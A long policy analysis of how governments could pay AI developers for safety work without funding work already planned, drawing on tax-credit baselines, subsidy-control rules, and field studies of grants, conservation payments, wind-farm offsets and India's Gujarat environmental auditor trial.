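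The base amount also can't be less than half of this year's research spending, and for a fast-growing company this minimum can turn the incremental credit into a flat one. Suppose an AI developer in its early years has average revenue of $2 billion and spends $1 billion on qualifying research. Three percent of its revenue is $60 million, so the minimum of $500 million applies and the credit is $100 million. The company gets 10 cents for every dollar of research, including research it would have done anyway. If the company spends another $10 million because of the credit, the government pays a total of $101 million for $10 million of additional research.

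Because of the 16% cap, this happens to any company that spends more than 32% of its average recent revenue on qualifying research, as many AI developers probably do.

A company can instead choose a simpler version of the credit. This version is worth 14% of the amount by which the company's research spending this year exceeds half of its average for the previous three years. A company whose spending never changes still gets a credit worth 7% of its research budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Tax Credit* notes that companies use both versions widely.

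GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress, found that a substantial portion of the credit went to research that companies would have done anyway. It estimated that in 2005 the credit cut the after-tax price of additional research by 6.4 to 7.3% overall. Individual companies could receive anywhere from nothing to 13% of their extra spending. GAO traced much of the problem to how the regular version of the credit sets its base.

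A safety credit could also copy the statute's requirement that a company count research in the same way for the base years as for the current year, even if the deadline for amending the old tax returns has passed. A developer that started to count protection against hijacked agents as safety research would then have to add its earlier spending on that work to the baseline. This would make relabelling much less profitable, provided the company's old records were detailed enough to identify the work.

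The credit also excludes research to the extent that a grant or contract pays for it, so a company can't collect twice for the same project. In its memo, Americans for Responsible Innovation says only that its proposed credit should "complement existing R&D incentives". Unless a rule prevents it, a developer might claim both credits for the same alignment research.

Some features of the research credit would be unhelpful for safety work. It doesn't cover routine quality-control testing or research after commercial production begins, so a standard evaluation might not qualify and a test of a released model probably wouldn't. The credit also counts in-house researchers' wages in full but generally only 65% of payments to outside researchers. A safety credit with the same rule would give developers a reason to test their own models rather than hire an independent evaluator.

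One part of the statute deals directly with displaced spending. Companies can claim a credit for paying universities to do basic research, but a "maintenance-of-effort amount" reduces the credit if they have cut their general donations to universities. Suppose a company used to donate $3 million a year, after adjusting for inflation, and now donates $1 million. The $2 million drop is subtracted from the research payments that earn the credit. The comparison period for most companies ended in 1983 or 1984, so the rule can't reduce the credit for an AI developer founded since then. But a similar rule in a safety credit could stop a developer from cutting its gifts to independent researchers and then claiming public money for a contract with the same people.

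### Tests that ask what would have happened

European subsidy rules rely less on formulas. The EU's General Block Exemption Regulation lets member states grant many kinds of aid without prior approval from the European Commission, but the aid must have an "incentive effect". This generally means that a company must apply before it starts work. If a large company receives one-off aid outside a general scheme, the government must also check documents showing that the money will materially increase the project's scope, total cost or speed.

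The application date is easy to check, and it excludes projects already under way. It is much less useful for work that a company does repeatedly. An AI developer tests every new model, so it could apply for aid before each round of tests and truthfully say the round hadn't begun. The extra requirement for large companies is more relevant to AI developers, because the company must explain how the aid will change the project.

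The UK's *Subsidy Control Act 2022* includes a principle headed "Costs that would be funded anyway". Subsidies should not normally cover costs that the recipient would have paid without them, according to *Main changes in UK subsidy control under the Act*, a summary by barristers at Landmark Chambers. A separate principle requires a subsidy to change the recipient's behaviour in a way that would not otherwise happen. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy tells public bodies that they must not award a subsidy unless they conclude that it is consistent with the principles, and gives natural disasters as an example of when they might pay ordinary costs.

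The public body has to reach this conclusion with whatever information it can get. A commentary published by Local Government Lawyer recommends robust evidence of the expected change, perhaps from the application form or from letters that the recipient sent before the decision. Such evidence is better than an explanation written after the award, but applicants already know when they fill in the form that they have to say the project depends on the money.

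Documents that a developer wrote for its own managers would be more convincing. If UK AISI were considering a subsidy for new evaluations, it could ask for the test plan and budget the developer approved before the subsidy was announced. A developer that expected a subsidy could still leave planned work out of these documents, but this would be harder if its engineers needed the plan to get staff and computing power.

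American grants to state and local governments often require recipients to use the money to "supplement, not supplant" their own funds. Federal education grants are the best-known example. Proving what a school district would have spent is difficult, so federal auditors have traditionally presumed that a grant replaced local money if it paid for something the law already required, or for something the district had paid for itself the year before. The district could rebut the second presumption by showing that it would have had to drop the activity without the grant.

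These presumptions would work fairly well for AI evaluations. A developer would have to explain why it needed public money for tests that California's SB 53 already led it to run, or for tests that appeared in last year's system card. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows its own plans. The presumptions would exclude much less in a fast-growing field, where a developer may be planning dozens of tests that no law requires and that it has never run.

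Federal education law also has a maintenance-of-effort test. A school district generally loses some of its grant if state and local spending falls below 90% of the previous year's level. The 10% margin allows for ordinary fluctuations. A similar test for AI developers would need some allowance too, because computing costs can fall quickly. Otherwise, a developer that ran the same tests for half the price would appear to have cut its safety effort in half.

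### Paying for existing research on purpose

Some government payment rules don't exclude the baseline. American defence contractors do a lot of research that no contract requires, which procurement rules call independent research and development. When the government pays a contractor's costs rather than a fixed price, the contractor can include a reasonable share of the cost of this research in its overheads. For major contractors, the Defense Department reimburses only projects of potential interest to it.

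A contractor that spends $100 million on eligible research and does half of its business under such contracts could recover roughly $50 million from the government. The contractor chooses the projects, and nobody has to show that the research would not have happened without the government's money.

This makes sense if the government wants its suppliers to keep up their technical expertise between contracts and treats research as a normal cost of doing business. A government could likewise decide that any company selling it advanced AI ought to have a strong safety team, and that the price should cover part of the team's cost. It shouldn't then count that money as paying for additional safety work.

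The existing rules probably apply to few AI developers. They matter mainly for cost-based contracts, while developers tend to sell access to their models at commercial prices. The Pentagon's prototype agreements also fall outside ordinary procurement rules. A developer selling at a fixed price can still recover its safety costs from the government, as it does from any customer.

### The ratchet effect

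A credit for growth over last year's spending seems to be the cheapest way to avoid paying for existing work, but it creates a ratchet effect because this year's spending becomes next year's baseline.

Take a credit of 25% on growth alone. If a developer spends an extra dollar this year, it gets 25 cents now, but next year's baseline is a dollar higher and next year's credit is 25 cents lower. With a discount rate of 10%, the developer's gain is

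$$0.25 - \frac{0.25}{1.10} \approx 0.023$$

or about 2.3 cents. The advertised rate of 25% has become an incentive of 2.3%, which comes only from getting the money a year early.

The result is the same if the developer raises its spending permanently. It gets 25 cents once for spending an extra dollar every year, which is also 2.3 cents per dollar after discounting. A company desperate for cash might discount the future at 30% a year, which would raise the incentive to about 5.8 cents.

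The calculation assumes that the developer will claim the credit again next year. If the credit expires after ten years, as the memo recommends, an extra dollar spent in the final year earns the full 25 cents because there is no later credit for it to reduce. A developer could gain about $2.5 million, before discounting, by moving $10 million of safety work from the ninth year to the tenth, and the public would pay more for the same work done later.

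Developers could also make their spending uneven on purpose. A developer that spends $40 million every year gets nothing, but if it alternates between $20 million and $60 million, it gets $10 million every second year for the same total spending. Safety teams can't triple in size one year and shrink back the next, but a developer could easily time large purchases of computing power or outside testing this way.

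Haykel's version, which pays 25% of all spending once a developer beats last year's figure, has a much weaker ratchet. As long as the developer expects to keep growing, an extra dollar this year earns 25 cents without reducing next year's subsidy. In exchange for this stronger incentive, the government also subsidizes all the existing work.

The hurdle can still distort a developer's plans when growth is uncertain. Suppose a developer spent $40 million last year and plans to spend $50 million this year and $45 million next year. It would get $12.5 million this year and nothing next year. If it instead spent $47 million and then $48 million, it would get $23.75 million over the two years for the same $95 million of work. The developer therefore has a strong reason to postpone some safety work, perhaps until after a model's release.

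### Choosing between baselines

A government can weaken the ratchet by averaging over several years, fixing the baseline permanently, or comparing developers with one another. Suppose a developer spends $40 million on safety at the start and would increase that by 20% a year without a subsidy, reaching about $69 million in the third year. The table assumes a 25% credit and a 10% discount rate for each kind of baseline.

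| Baseline | Gain from an extra dollar | Third-year payment if the developer changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Last year as a hurdle, with credit on all spending | 25 cents while spending keeps growing | $17.3 million |
| Last year's spending | 2.3 cents | $2.9 million |
| Half the average of the last three years | 14.6 cents | $11.2 million |
| Fixed at the original $40 million | 25 cents | $7.3 million |
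| Last year's average for five developers that spend the same | 20.5 cents | $2.9 million |

A fixed baseline removes the ratchet, because nothing the developer does now can change it. But it goes out of date. By the tenth year, the developer in this example would be spending about $248 million, and the government would be paying $52 million a year for growth the developer had planned all along. The US research credit still uses figures from the 1980s for some companies. A baseline for AI spending would go out of date sooner, because AI spending changes far faster than most research budgets.

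The government could reset the baseline every five years. A developer that permanently raised its spending just after a reset would then gain about 9.5 cents per dollar, which is four times the incentive under an annual reset. It would also have a strong reason to spend as little as possible in the year that determined the next baseline.

An industry-wide baseline does well in the table because one developer's spending has only a small effect on the average. If the government left each developer out of its own comparison group, the incentive would be the full 25 cents. But the example assumes all five developers spend the same amount. A developer far below the average earns nothing for a modest improvement, even though a small safety team may have the most valuable work left to do. Five companies could also agree to keep the average down.

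The comparison has to allow for size as well. A government might do this by setting the baseline at the industry's average ratio of safety spending to total research spending. All the companies would then have to define safety the same way, and they currently describe their work so differently that even their system cards are hard to compare. If the baseline came from a company's own past spending instead, that company would only have to keep its own definition consistent.

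Companies that invested early often complain that baselines penalise them. *Base Amount*, a guide by the tax consultancy Swanson Reed, points out that companies with high research spending relative to revenue in the 1980s are at a disadvantage under the regular US credit because they must exceed a higher base.

The same thing could happen to AI developers. Suppose one developer spent $40 million on safety last year and plans to spend $44 million this year, while a rival of the same size spent $5 million and plans to spend $20 million. A 25% credit on growth would pay the first developer $1 million and the rival $3.75 million, although neither changed its plans because of the credit and the rival still spends less than half as much on safety. The credit would systematically disadvantage more cautious companies, which Fist and colleagues want AI policies to avoid.

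With an industry-wide baseline of $25 million, the first developer would receive $4.75 million and the rival nothing. The government would then be paying the first developer for work it had already planned, although this outcome seems fairer. If the government cares only about additional work, it has no reason to reward either company for what it did in the past.

The complaint is stronger when it concerns developers' future spending. If they expect a subsidy based on this year's spending, they have a reason to delay safety work until the programme begins. The government could prevent this by choosing base years that ended before anyone proposed the programme. Those years would soon be out of date, so it would also need to announce in advance how the baseline will rise, for example by 20% a year. If the baseline in the example above rose at that rate, the government would pay nothing for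 planned growth and still give the developer 25 cents for each dollar beyond that. But the government would have to estimate the growth rate, and the developer would have an incentive to argue for a lower figure.

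## Field studies of whether subsidies bought extra work

Tax and grant rules set a baseline before any money is paid. Researchers can also estimate afterwards what recipients would have done without the subsidy, but they need a comparison group of similar people or companies that got no payment. The most useful studies cover company research, forests, farmland and wind farms.

### Grants to small companies

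The US Small Business Innovation Research programme gives federal research grants to small companies. Two economists who studied it came to nearly opposite conclusions.

Companies that win more grants may do more research because of the grants, or they may win more grants because they already do more research. Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, estimated both relationships together for a sample of young, publicly traded technology companies. Larger companies that seemed to do more research did win more grants. After allowing for this, he found that the grants had no effect on employment and that companies cut their own research spending by a dollar for every dollar they received.

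This is complete crowding out, meaning the grants added no research. An article published by the Cato Institute uses the same programme to argue that subsidies can look successful while paying for projects that didn't need them.

Wallsten's result depends on his equations correctly describing why companies win grants. If companies tended to apply when their own money was running out, for example, their research spending might have fallen even without the grants.

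Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, had a better comparison group. The Department of Energy ranks the companies that apply for its share of these grants, and Howell compared those just above the cut-off with those just below it, a method called regression discontinuity design. The two groups should be about equally promising, so a later difference between them probably comes from the grant.

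An early-stage grant, worth $150,000 in the later years of the programme Howell studied, roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier version of her paper, reports a rise from 10% to 19%. Grant winners also had more patents and revenue. The benefits were larger for companies that were short of money.

In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her work, Howell writes that the first-stage grants did not, on average, crowd out private capital. The larger second-stage grants had much less effect than the first-stage ones. They slightly increased patents, weighted by citations from other patents, and had no other measurable effect. Almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for the second stage, and Howell found signs that weaker companies were more likely to apply.

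Howell's comparison is convincing for energy companies that ranked near the cut-off, but it may not hold for those far above it. Howell measured outside investment, patents and revenue, while Wallsten measured companies' own research spending. A company could attract new investors and still spend less of its own money on the project that won the grant.

### Tax relief and defence research

Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023), in *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, studied a change in the size limits that decide which British companies qualify for research tax relief. They compared companies just above and just below the threshold, according to *Firms’ R&D investments increase innovation* from VATT, a Finnish economic research institute. The relief led companies to do more research and produce more patents, and the effects lasted up to seven years. Companies working on similar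 technologies also innovated more.

The 2016 version, *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, estimates that research spending rose by about 2.6% for every 1% fall in its after-tax cost. It also estimates that British companies would have done about 10% less research between 2006 and 2011 without the relief.

The strength of this response largely determines what the government pays for each added dollar of research. If the relief covers a share $s$ of the cost, and spending rises by $e$ percent for each 1% fall in cost, then the government pays roughly

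$$\frac{1 + es}{e}$$

for each added dollar. With 10% relief and a response of 2.6, this is about 48 cents. With a response of 0.5, it is $2.10, because most of the relief goes to research that the company would have done anyway.

Companies can also claim relief by relabelling existing projects, a long-standing worry that the American Economic Association's *Innovation output* (2023) describes. Counting patents helps with this, since a company can't get a patent just by relabelling a project.

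The strong response comes mainly from companies that had trouble raising money. The 2016 version suggests that the estimate is high because the companies were fairly small. A very large company may not respond as much.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) studied whole industries in OECD countries and individual French companies. Governments may fund industries that are about to grow anyway, which would make public money look more effective than it is. To avoid this problem, they used predicted changes in defence research spending, because military budgets often rise for reasons unrelated to an industry's commercial prospects, as they did in many countries after 2001.

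Moretti and colleagues found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research. The estimate varies somewhat between versions of the paper, and ITIF (2019), a US technology think tank, reported 4.3% from a November 2019 version. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries.

These percentages are easy to misread because the gain per public dollar also depends on how much public and private research there already is. Suppose an industry has $20 billion of public research and $100 billion of private research. A 10% increase in public funding costs $2 billion, and a 5% increase in private research is worth $5 billion, so each public dollar brings in $2.50 of private research. If private research were $20 billion, the same percentages would mean each public dollar brings in 50 cents.

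The method also assumes that higher defence research budgets affect private research only through the funding itself. If a military build-up also leads companies to expect large weapons orders, they may do more research to win them.

### Why the research findings disagree

| Study | Recipients | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallsten | Young, publicly traded technology companies | Companies' own research spending | Fell by a dollar per dollar of grant |
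| Howell | Applicants for energy grants | Venture capital, patents and revenue | Rose after early-stage grants; little change after larger ones |
| Dechezleprêtre and colleagues | British companies near a size limit | Research and patents | Rose, mainly at companies short of money |
| Moretti and colleagues | Industries in OECD countries; French companies | Privately funded research | Rose by 5% to 6% for a 10% rise in public funding |

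Company size doesn't explain the pattern very well. Wallsten and Howell each studied the same small-business programme and got very different results. Moretti and colleagues found added private spending across whole industries, which presumably include very large defence contractors.

Access to money explains more. A grant lets a company go ahead with a good project it couldn't borrow to pay for, but a company that can easily raise money has probably funded its best projects already. The companies Wallsten studied could sell shares on the stock market, which may be why the grants added so little. The same explanation would also fit Howell's second-stage result, since a company that has raised venture capital has less need for another grant.

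The studies also measure different things. A company might cut its own budget after winning a grant while its rivals spend more to keep up. Wallsten's measure would show crowding out, but an industry-wide measure could show an increase in spending.

Tax relief makes each extra dollar of research cheaper, so even a company with plenty of money has some reason to do more. But a fixed grant smaller than the company's planned budget may not change the cost of the next project.

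### Paying forest owners in Uganda

In *Cash for carbon*, Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017) ran a randomised trial of paying forest owners in western Uganda to keep their trees standing. The researchers used public lotteries to choose 60 of 121 villages. From 2011 to 2013, forest owners in those villages could sign up to receive about $28 per hectare per year if they left their forest intact. A local conservation charity made spot checks. Owners in the other 61 villages received no offer, so their behaviour shows what happens without payment.

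Satellite images from about 18 months into the programme showed that tree cover had fallen by 4.2% in villages with the programme and by 9.1% in the others. The researchers measured tree cover across whole villages, so they would have noticed if owners had protected their enrolled forest and cut trees nearby instead. They found no evidence of this.

The trial measured the average effect, so it doesn't show which owners would have kept their trees without payment. But about 91% of tree cover survived in the villages without payments, so the programme probably paid mostly for trees that would have survived anyway. In the villages with the programme, 32% of the 564 owners surveyed enrolled. If they owned about the same share of the trees, the programme covered 32 of every 100 hectares of trees and saved about 5, or roughly 15% of the area covered. This estimate is very rough because enrolled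 owners may have had more or less forest than their neighbours.

Even so, the researchers valued the delay in carbon emissions at 2.4 times the programme's cost. The payments were low enough that a government or charity could waste most of the money and still get benefits worth more than it spent.

The images were taken before the payments ended, so they can't show whether owners cleared their forest afterwards. This matters more for a payment that funds a permanent safety team than for one that funds an evaluation, which a developer can't undo once it has run the tests.

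### Auctions for trees and farmland

The Ugandan programme offered everyone the same price. Some governments hold auctions instead, hoping to find the people who can do the work most cheaply.

In *Private Information and the Allocation of Land Use Subsidies in Malawi*, Jack (2013) randomly assigned 228 households to an auction for tree-planting contracts and 205 to a lottery for the same contracts. Each winner planted 50 seedlings on half an acre. According to J-PAL's *Improving the Allocation of Land Use Subsidies Through Self-Selection in Malawi*, winners received about $0.43 for each tree still alive at each of four inspections over three years. A household could earn at most about $85, or 10% of an average household's income.

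The lowest bidders won the auction, and all received a price set by the first losing bid. Lottery winners received the same price, so the two groups differed only in how Jack chose them. After three years, tree survival was 10.5 percentage points higher among auction winners, and each surviving tree cost 30% less. Low bidders seem to have known that they could look after trees more easily than other households could.

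Jack paid both groups, so the trial doesn't measure how many trees households would have planted without payment. She writes that few farmers plant trees without some encouragement, which suggests most of the planting was additional. She also warns that picking the lowest bidders may change little in programmes that pay owners not to cut down forests, since some of them would have left their trees standing anyway.

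The US Conservation Reserve Program shows how serious this problem can be. It pays landowners $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion a year to stop farming some of their land for ten years and plant grass, trees or wildlife habitat. Landowners bid for contracts, and the government scores each bid on price, planting type and the land's environmental sensitivity. Every bid above a cut-off score wins.

*Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets* (Aspelund and Russo, 2024) compared bidders just above and just below the cut-off in seven auctions between 2009 and 2021, using satellite data and farmers' own reports to see which land they farmed. The share of land farmed was about 8 percentage points lower among winners than among losers. Winners typically put around a third of their land under contract, so the gap would have been much larger if they would otherwise have farmed all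 the contracted land.

Aspelund and Russo estimate that only about 26% of winners near the cut-off took land out of farming because of the subsidy. Their estimates range from 21% to 31%. The average bid was $83 per acre per year, so the government would pay about $320 a year for each acre that the subsidy took out of farming.

The effect was small because many losing bidders had also stopped farming their land, not because winning bidders broke the rules. Aerial photographs of more than 1,000 contracted fields showed no sign of illegal farming.

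The programme already has a rule meant to prevent this. Unless landowners are renewing a contract, they must have farmed the land for at least four years during a set period before the auction. Like a baseline based on a developer's past spending, this history shows only past behaviour. Someone who farmed poor land five years ago may since have decided that it isn't worth planting.

Bids also gave some information about who would conserve anyway. In the 2016 auction, 82% of bidders lost, so Aspelund and Russo could see what most of them did without a contract. Losers who had bid lower were less likely to farm the land. Contract theory predicts this problem, because someone who has no plans to farm gives up little by promising not to.

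Auctions therefore seem to work well when few people would do the work unpaid, as in Malawi, and poorly when many would. For AI safety, this suggests using auctions to fund neglected alignment research rather than standard evaluations that most developers already run.

The government could also change how it scores bids. Aspelund and Russo simulated auctions that took account of how likely each bidder was to conserve without a contract, using information such as soil quality and the type of planting the landowner chose. The estimated benefit to society was $284 million higher per auction than the $126 million from the existing design. A large share of the gain came from a single adjustment that applied to everyone, so the government could get that share without predicting each landowner's behaviour very accurately.

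These gains come from a model, and the government has not tried the new scoring in the field. The model also assumes that changing the auction wouldn't attract new bidders. The 26% figure applies only near the cut-off, and winners with very low bids may have been even less likely to farm.

Suppose two AI developers bid to run the same new evaluation. One asks for $2 million but has an 80% chance of running it without the subsidy, while the other asks for $4 million and has a 20% chance. Dividing each bid by the chance that the developer wouldn't otherwise run the evaluation gives the expected cost per extra evaluation, which is $10 million for the first developer and $5 million for the second. The government should choose the $4 million bid if it can estimate those chances reasonably well.

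### Reviewing Indian wind farms one by one

A government might instead ask applicants to prove that they need the money. The Clean Development Mechanism, the world's largest carbon offset programme, did this for energy projects in developing countries. Approved projects received credits for avoiding emissions and sold the credits to polluters in richer countries. To qualify, a wind farm generally had to show that its expected return would be below a benchmark without the credits and above it with them. National authorities, an outside evaluator and the programme's board reviewed each application.

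*Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) examined whether subsidised wind farms in India would have been built anyway. It looked for unsubsidised wind farms built in the same state and year as a subsidised one, but smaller, less windy and farther from the electricity grid. If the worse project went ahead without a subsidy, the better one almost certainly would have too.

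In 2011, developers built a 91.8-megawatt wind farm with carbon credits at Jangi. The same year, an unsubsidised farm of only 7.5 megawatts went up ten miles away, on a less windy site farther from a substation, so the larger farm very likely didn't need the credits.

The data covered 1,346 wind farms, of which 476 had registered for credits. By this test, 257 of the 476 would very likely have gone ahead anyway, and they received 52% of the credits. Both figures are minimums, because some of the other 219 may not have needed a subsidy either but had no clearly worse neighbour for comparison.

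Choosing wind farms at random would probably have worked better than the official review. Calel and colleagues simulated 100,000 lotteries that gave credits to the same number of wind farms each year as the review did. About two-thirds of the lotteries selected fewer projects that clearly didn't need the credits, and 99.6% gave such projects fewer credits.

The main weakness of the method is that a wind farm might have hidden costs that made it less profitable than it looked. To check for this, the researchers examined about 200 approved applications that they couldn't match to any completed wind farm. Many of these projects were probably too unprofitable to build even with credits. The method would have classed credits as clearly unnecessary for only 6.8% of them, compared with 54% of the subsidised farms that developers built. It therefore seems to identify profitable projects fairly well.

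The official review depended on forecasts that reviewers couldn't easily verify, and applicants often left out the data behind their calculations. Calel and colleagues think the Indian authorities also favoured large projects in good locations because these contributed more to national development goals. But investors were most likely to fund those projects without help.

AI safety grants could easily go wrong in the same way. Reviewers prefer strong proposals from experienced teams, which can often get funding elsewhere. A government should probably judge a proposal's quality separately from its need for money, since a strong proposal may have little need for it.

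Payments under the same offset programme also sometimes added to the problem they were meant to solve. Some refrigerant factories in China and Russia ran overtime to produce more of a powerful greenhouse gas, because the credits for destroying it were worth more than the refrigerant. Paying developers for each safety flaw they fix could have the same effect if they can release careless early versions and then collect money for repairing them.

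### Applying the findings to AI developers

These studies cover farmers, energy companies and manufacturers rather than AI safety grants. Governments have paid AI developers so little for safety work that there is hardly anything to study yet. The percentages shouldn't be applied to AI, so the 26% figure for American farmland doesn't imply that 26% of subsidized AI evaluations would not have happened without the subsidy.

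Most of the methods need far more recipients than the AI industry has. The conservation auctions in Aspelund and Russo's data attracted an average of 36,763 bidders. If a government ranked the five leading developers and paid the top three, a comparison at the cut-off would involve one company on each side. VATT suggests varying tax relief rates by company size so that economists can evaluate the relief later. This would be useful in a programme with thousands of small companies, but it wouldn't help much with five large ones.

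A developer that doesn't receive a payment is also a poor comparison, because it may react to what its rivals do. Suppose a paid developer runs 30 extra tests and an unpaid rival runs 20 more to keep up. Comparing the two would suggest that the payment led to 10 extra tests, when it really led to 50. If the rival instead cut its testing by 20 to release a model sooner, the comparison would suggest 50 extra tests, when the industry had run only 10 more. The researchers in Uganda could reasonably treat one village as separate from another, but the leading AI developers compete for the same customers and staff.

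The grants Howell studied made a difference to start-ups that struggled to raise money. A leading developer can usually pay for an evaluation if it wants one, so a lack of funds is unlikely to be stopping it. Howell's result is more relevant to small evaluators, university groups and start-ups that build tools for checking AI systems.

Moretti and colleagues' estimate would give absurd answers for AI safety. Suppose the government spends $10 million a year on safety research and developers spend $1 billion. An extra $1 million of public money would be a 10% increase, which by their estimate would raise private spending by 5%, or $50 million. The estimate comes from industries where governments already fund a lot of research, so it is weak evidence about fields where they fund almost none. It also covers research in general, so any added spending might go into making models more powerful.

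Baselines change faster in AI than in most of these programmes. A ten-year conservation contract makes some sense because landowners don't usually change their plans every few months. But even in Malawi, households' bids predicted tree survival less well as time passed. OpenAI retired three of its four in-house hacking evaluations in five months, so a study of whether a subsidy for those tests worked would have come too late to be much help in designing the next subsidy.

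Some lessons still seem likely to hold for AI safety work. A government that picks the lowest bid will tend to pay for work the bidder already planned to do, however many bidders there are. AI developers, like wind farm developers, also have a reason to exaggerate their need for money, and an AI developer's forecast of its own safety work is probably even harder to check than the return on a wind farm.

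A payment can also be worthwhile when most of it funds work that would have happened anyway, as in Uganda, but only if the added work is very valuable compared with its price. This argument supports cheap tests of severe dangers better than it supports a broad subsidy for a developer's whole safety budget.

Governments could adapt some of these methods to AI. Calel and colleagues' approach needs only one good comparison for each project. If a small developer tests its model for biological weapons risks without public money, a richer developer with a more capable model would probably have done so too. The comparison is weaker than for wind farms, which investors build to make a profit, because the smaller developer might simply care more about safety.

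A government could also randomise tests instead of companies. Suppose it agrees with a developer on a list of 40 useful tests, then draws 20 at random and pays $500,000 for each. The developer runs all 20, and over the next year it also runs 12 of the 20 unfunded tests. This suggests that 60% of the funded tests would have happened anyway, so the $10 million bought 8 extra tests at $1.25 million each.

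The developer could spoil this experiment by holding back unfunded tests to make the payments look more effective, especially if it expected the government to use the result to set future payments. It might also have the same effect unintentionally by moving staff from unfunded tests to funded ones. The government would therefore need to track the developer's total testing. It would also be unwise to leave an urgent safety test to chance.

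Grants to outside researchers would be easier to evaluate. Britain's Alignment Project funds many separate projects, so if it ranks its applicants, economists could compare those just above the funding line with those just below it, as Howell did. They could check whether the rejected researchers found other funding, pursued the same idea more slowly or dropped it. Perhaps a few dozen applicants would be near the line, so the estimate would be imprecise, but it would be direct evidence about AI safety research.

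## Who should pay the auditor

A government could pay the evaluators who examine AI developers instead of subsidising the developers. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no audit market that worked differently. Their trial in India found that audits under this arrangement could be very inaccurate and that a different system made them much better. But the new system did not lead to more audits, and public money might not lead to more AI audits either, because developers and donors already fund AI evaluators.

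### The conflict of interest

An auditor who writes a critical report may lose the client, and this risk can matter even if the client never makes a threat. If companies prefer lenient auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business. A lenient auditor can also charge less, because skipping measurements saves money.

Credit ratings show a similar problem. Some agencies charge the company that issues a bond, while others charge the investors who use the rating. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that one agency of each type gave to the same companies. According to Duflo and colleagues, the two agencies disagreed more when the agency paid by issuers plausibly had more business at stake. This suggests fees influenced the ratings, although companies that bring in more business may also differ in other ways.

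Being close to the sale may affect accuracy even within a single rating agency. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that an agency's surveillance team judged collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors, more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team did.

One partial remedy is to make the fee independent of the result. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required payment upfront. AEF-1, the voluntary standard for AI evaluators, likewise says that payment should not depend on findings. Brundage and colleagues think this is not enough, because an evaluator may still expect to lose future work or access if it writes a bad report.

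### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting factories to hire an environmental auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state regulator. Auditors that file false reports can lose their certification, and no audit firm may examine the same plant for more than three years in a row.

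Despite these rules, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost about $800. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new system at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

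- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee of about $900 per audit, which covered the average cost and left a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
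- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of readings for particulate matter, an air pollutant, were over the legal limit. In the back-checks, 59% were.

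The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit. Some 73% fell between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. A reading just under the limit makes a plant look compliant and arouses less suspicion than an extremely low one. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed the plant was within the limit.

The new system cut this false reporting by about 80%. But 39% of auditors' particulate readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of back-check readings, so some false reporting continued. Attracting more honest firms can't fully explain the improvement, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year and reported more violations at plants under the new one.

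Plants under the new system also polluted less. Their average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with most of the improvement in water pollution. This estimate is a little uncertain because a few control plants had extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the rules. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

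Honest audits of AI developers might therefore change little unless someone acts on them. Customers, insurers or a company's board could do so, but no US agency currently has general power to block a model's release because of bad audit results.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. Gujarat's regulator introduced random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study. The state also began paying for all these audits centrally, according to the researchers' grant report, reproduced on Grantome. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the effects could weaken later, for example if the people doing the rechecks started to collude with auditors.

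### Which parts of the reform mattered

The trial can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system received the whole package. There were too few plants to test each part separately.

The higher fee, random assignment and back-checks probably also depend on one another. With only a higher fee, an auditor could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. With only random assignment, the fee might not cover real measurements. With only back-checks, a plant could still look for a lenient auditor, so leniency would still bring in business.

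The higher fee alone did not make honesty profitable. The researchers estimated that proper measurements cost an auditor about $520 more per audit, while the average payment rose by about $420. The typical auditor would have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings, so the risk of getting caught probably mattered a lot.

The evidence on the bonuses and back-checks is weaker. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not randomise when the bonuses started, so something else could have caused the jump. Audit firms also reported more accurately at plants under the old system after a back-check on one of their clients in that system.

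A government that copied only the central payment therefore couldn't count on similar results.

The new system did not noticeably increase the number of audits. In 2009, 70% of plants in the new system submitted an audit, compared with 74% of the others. In 2010 the figures were 70% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

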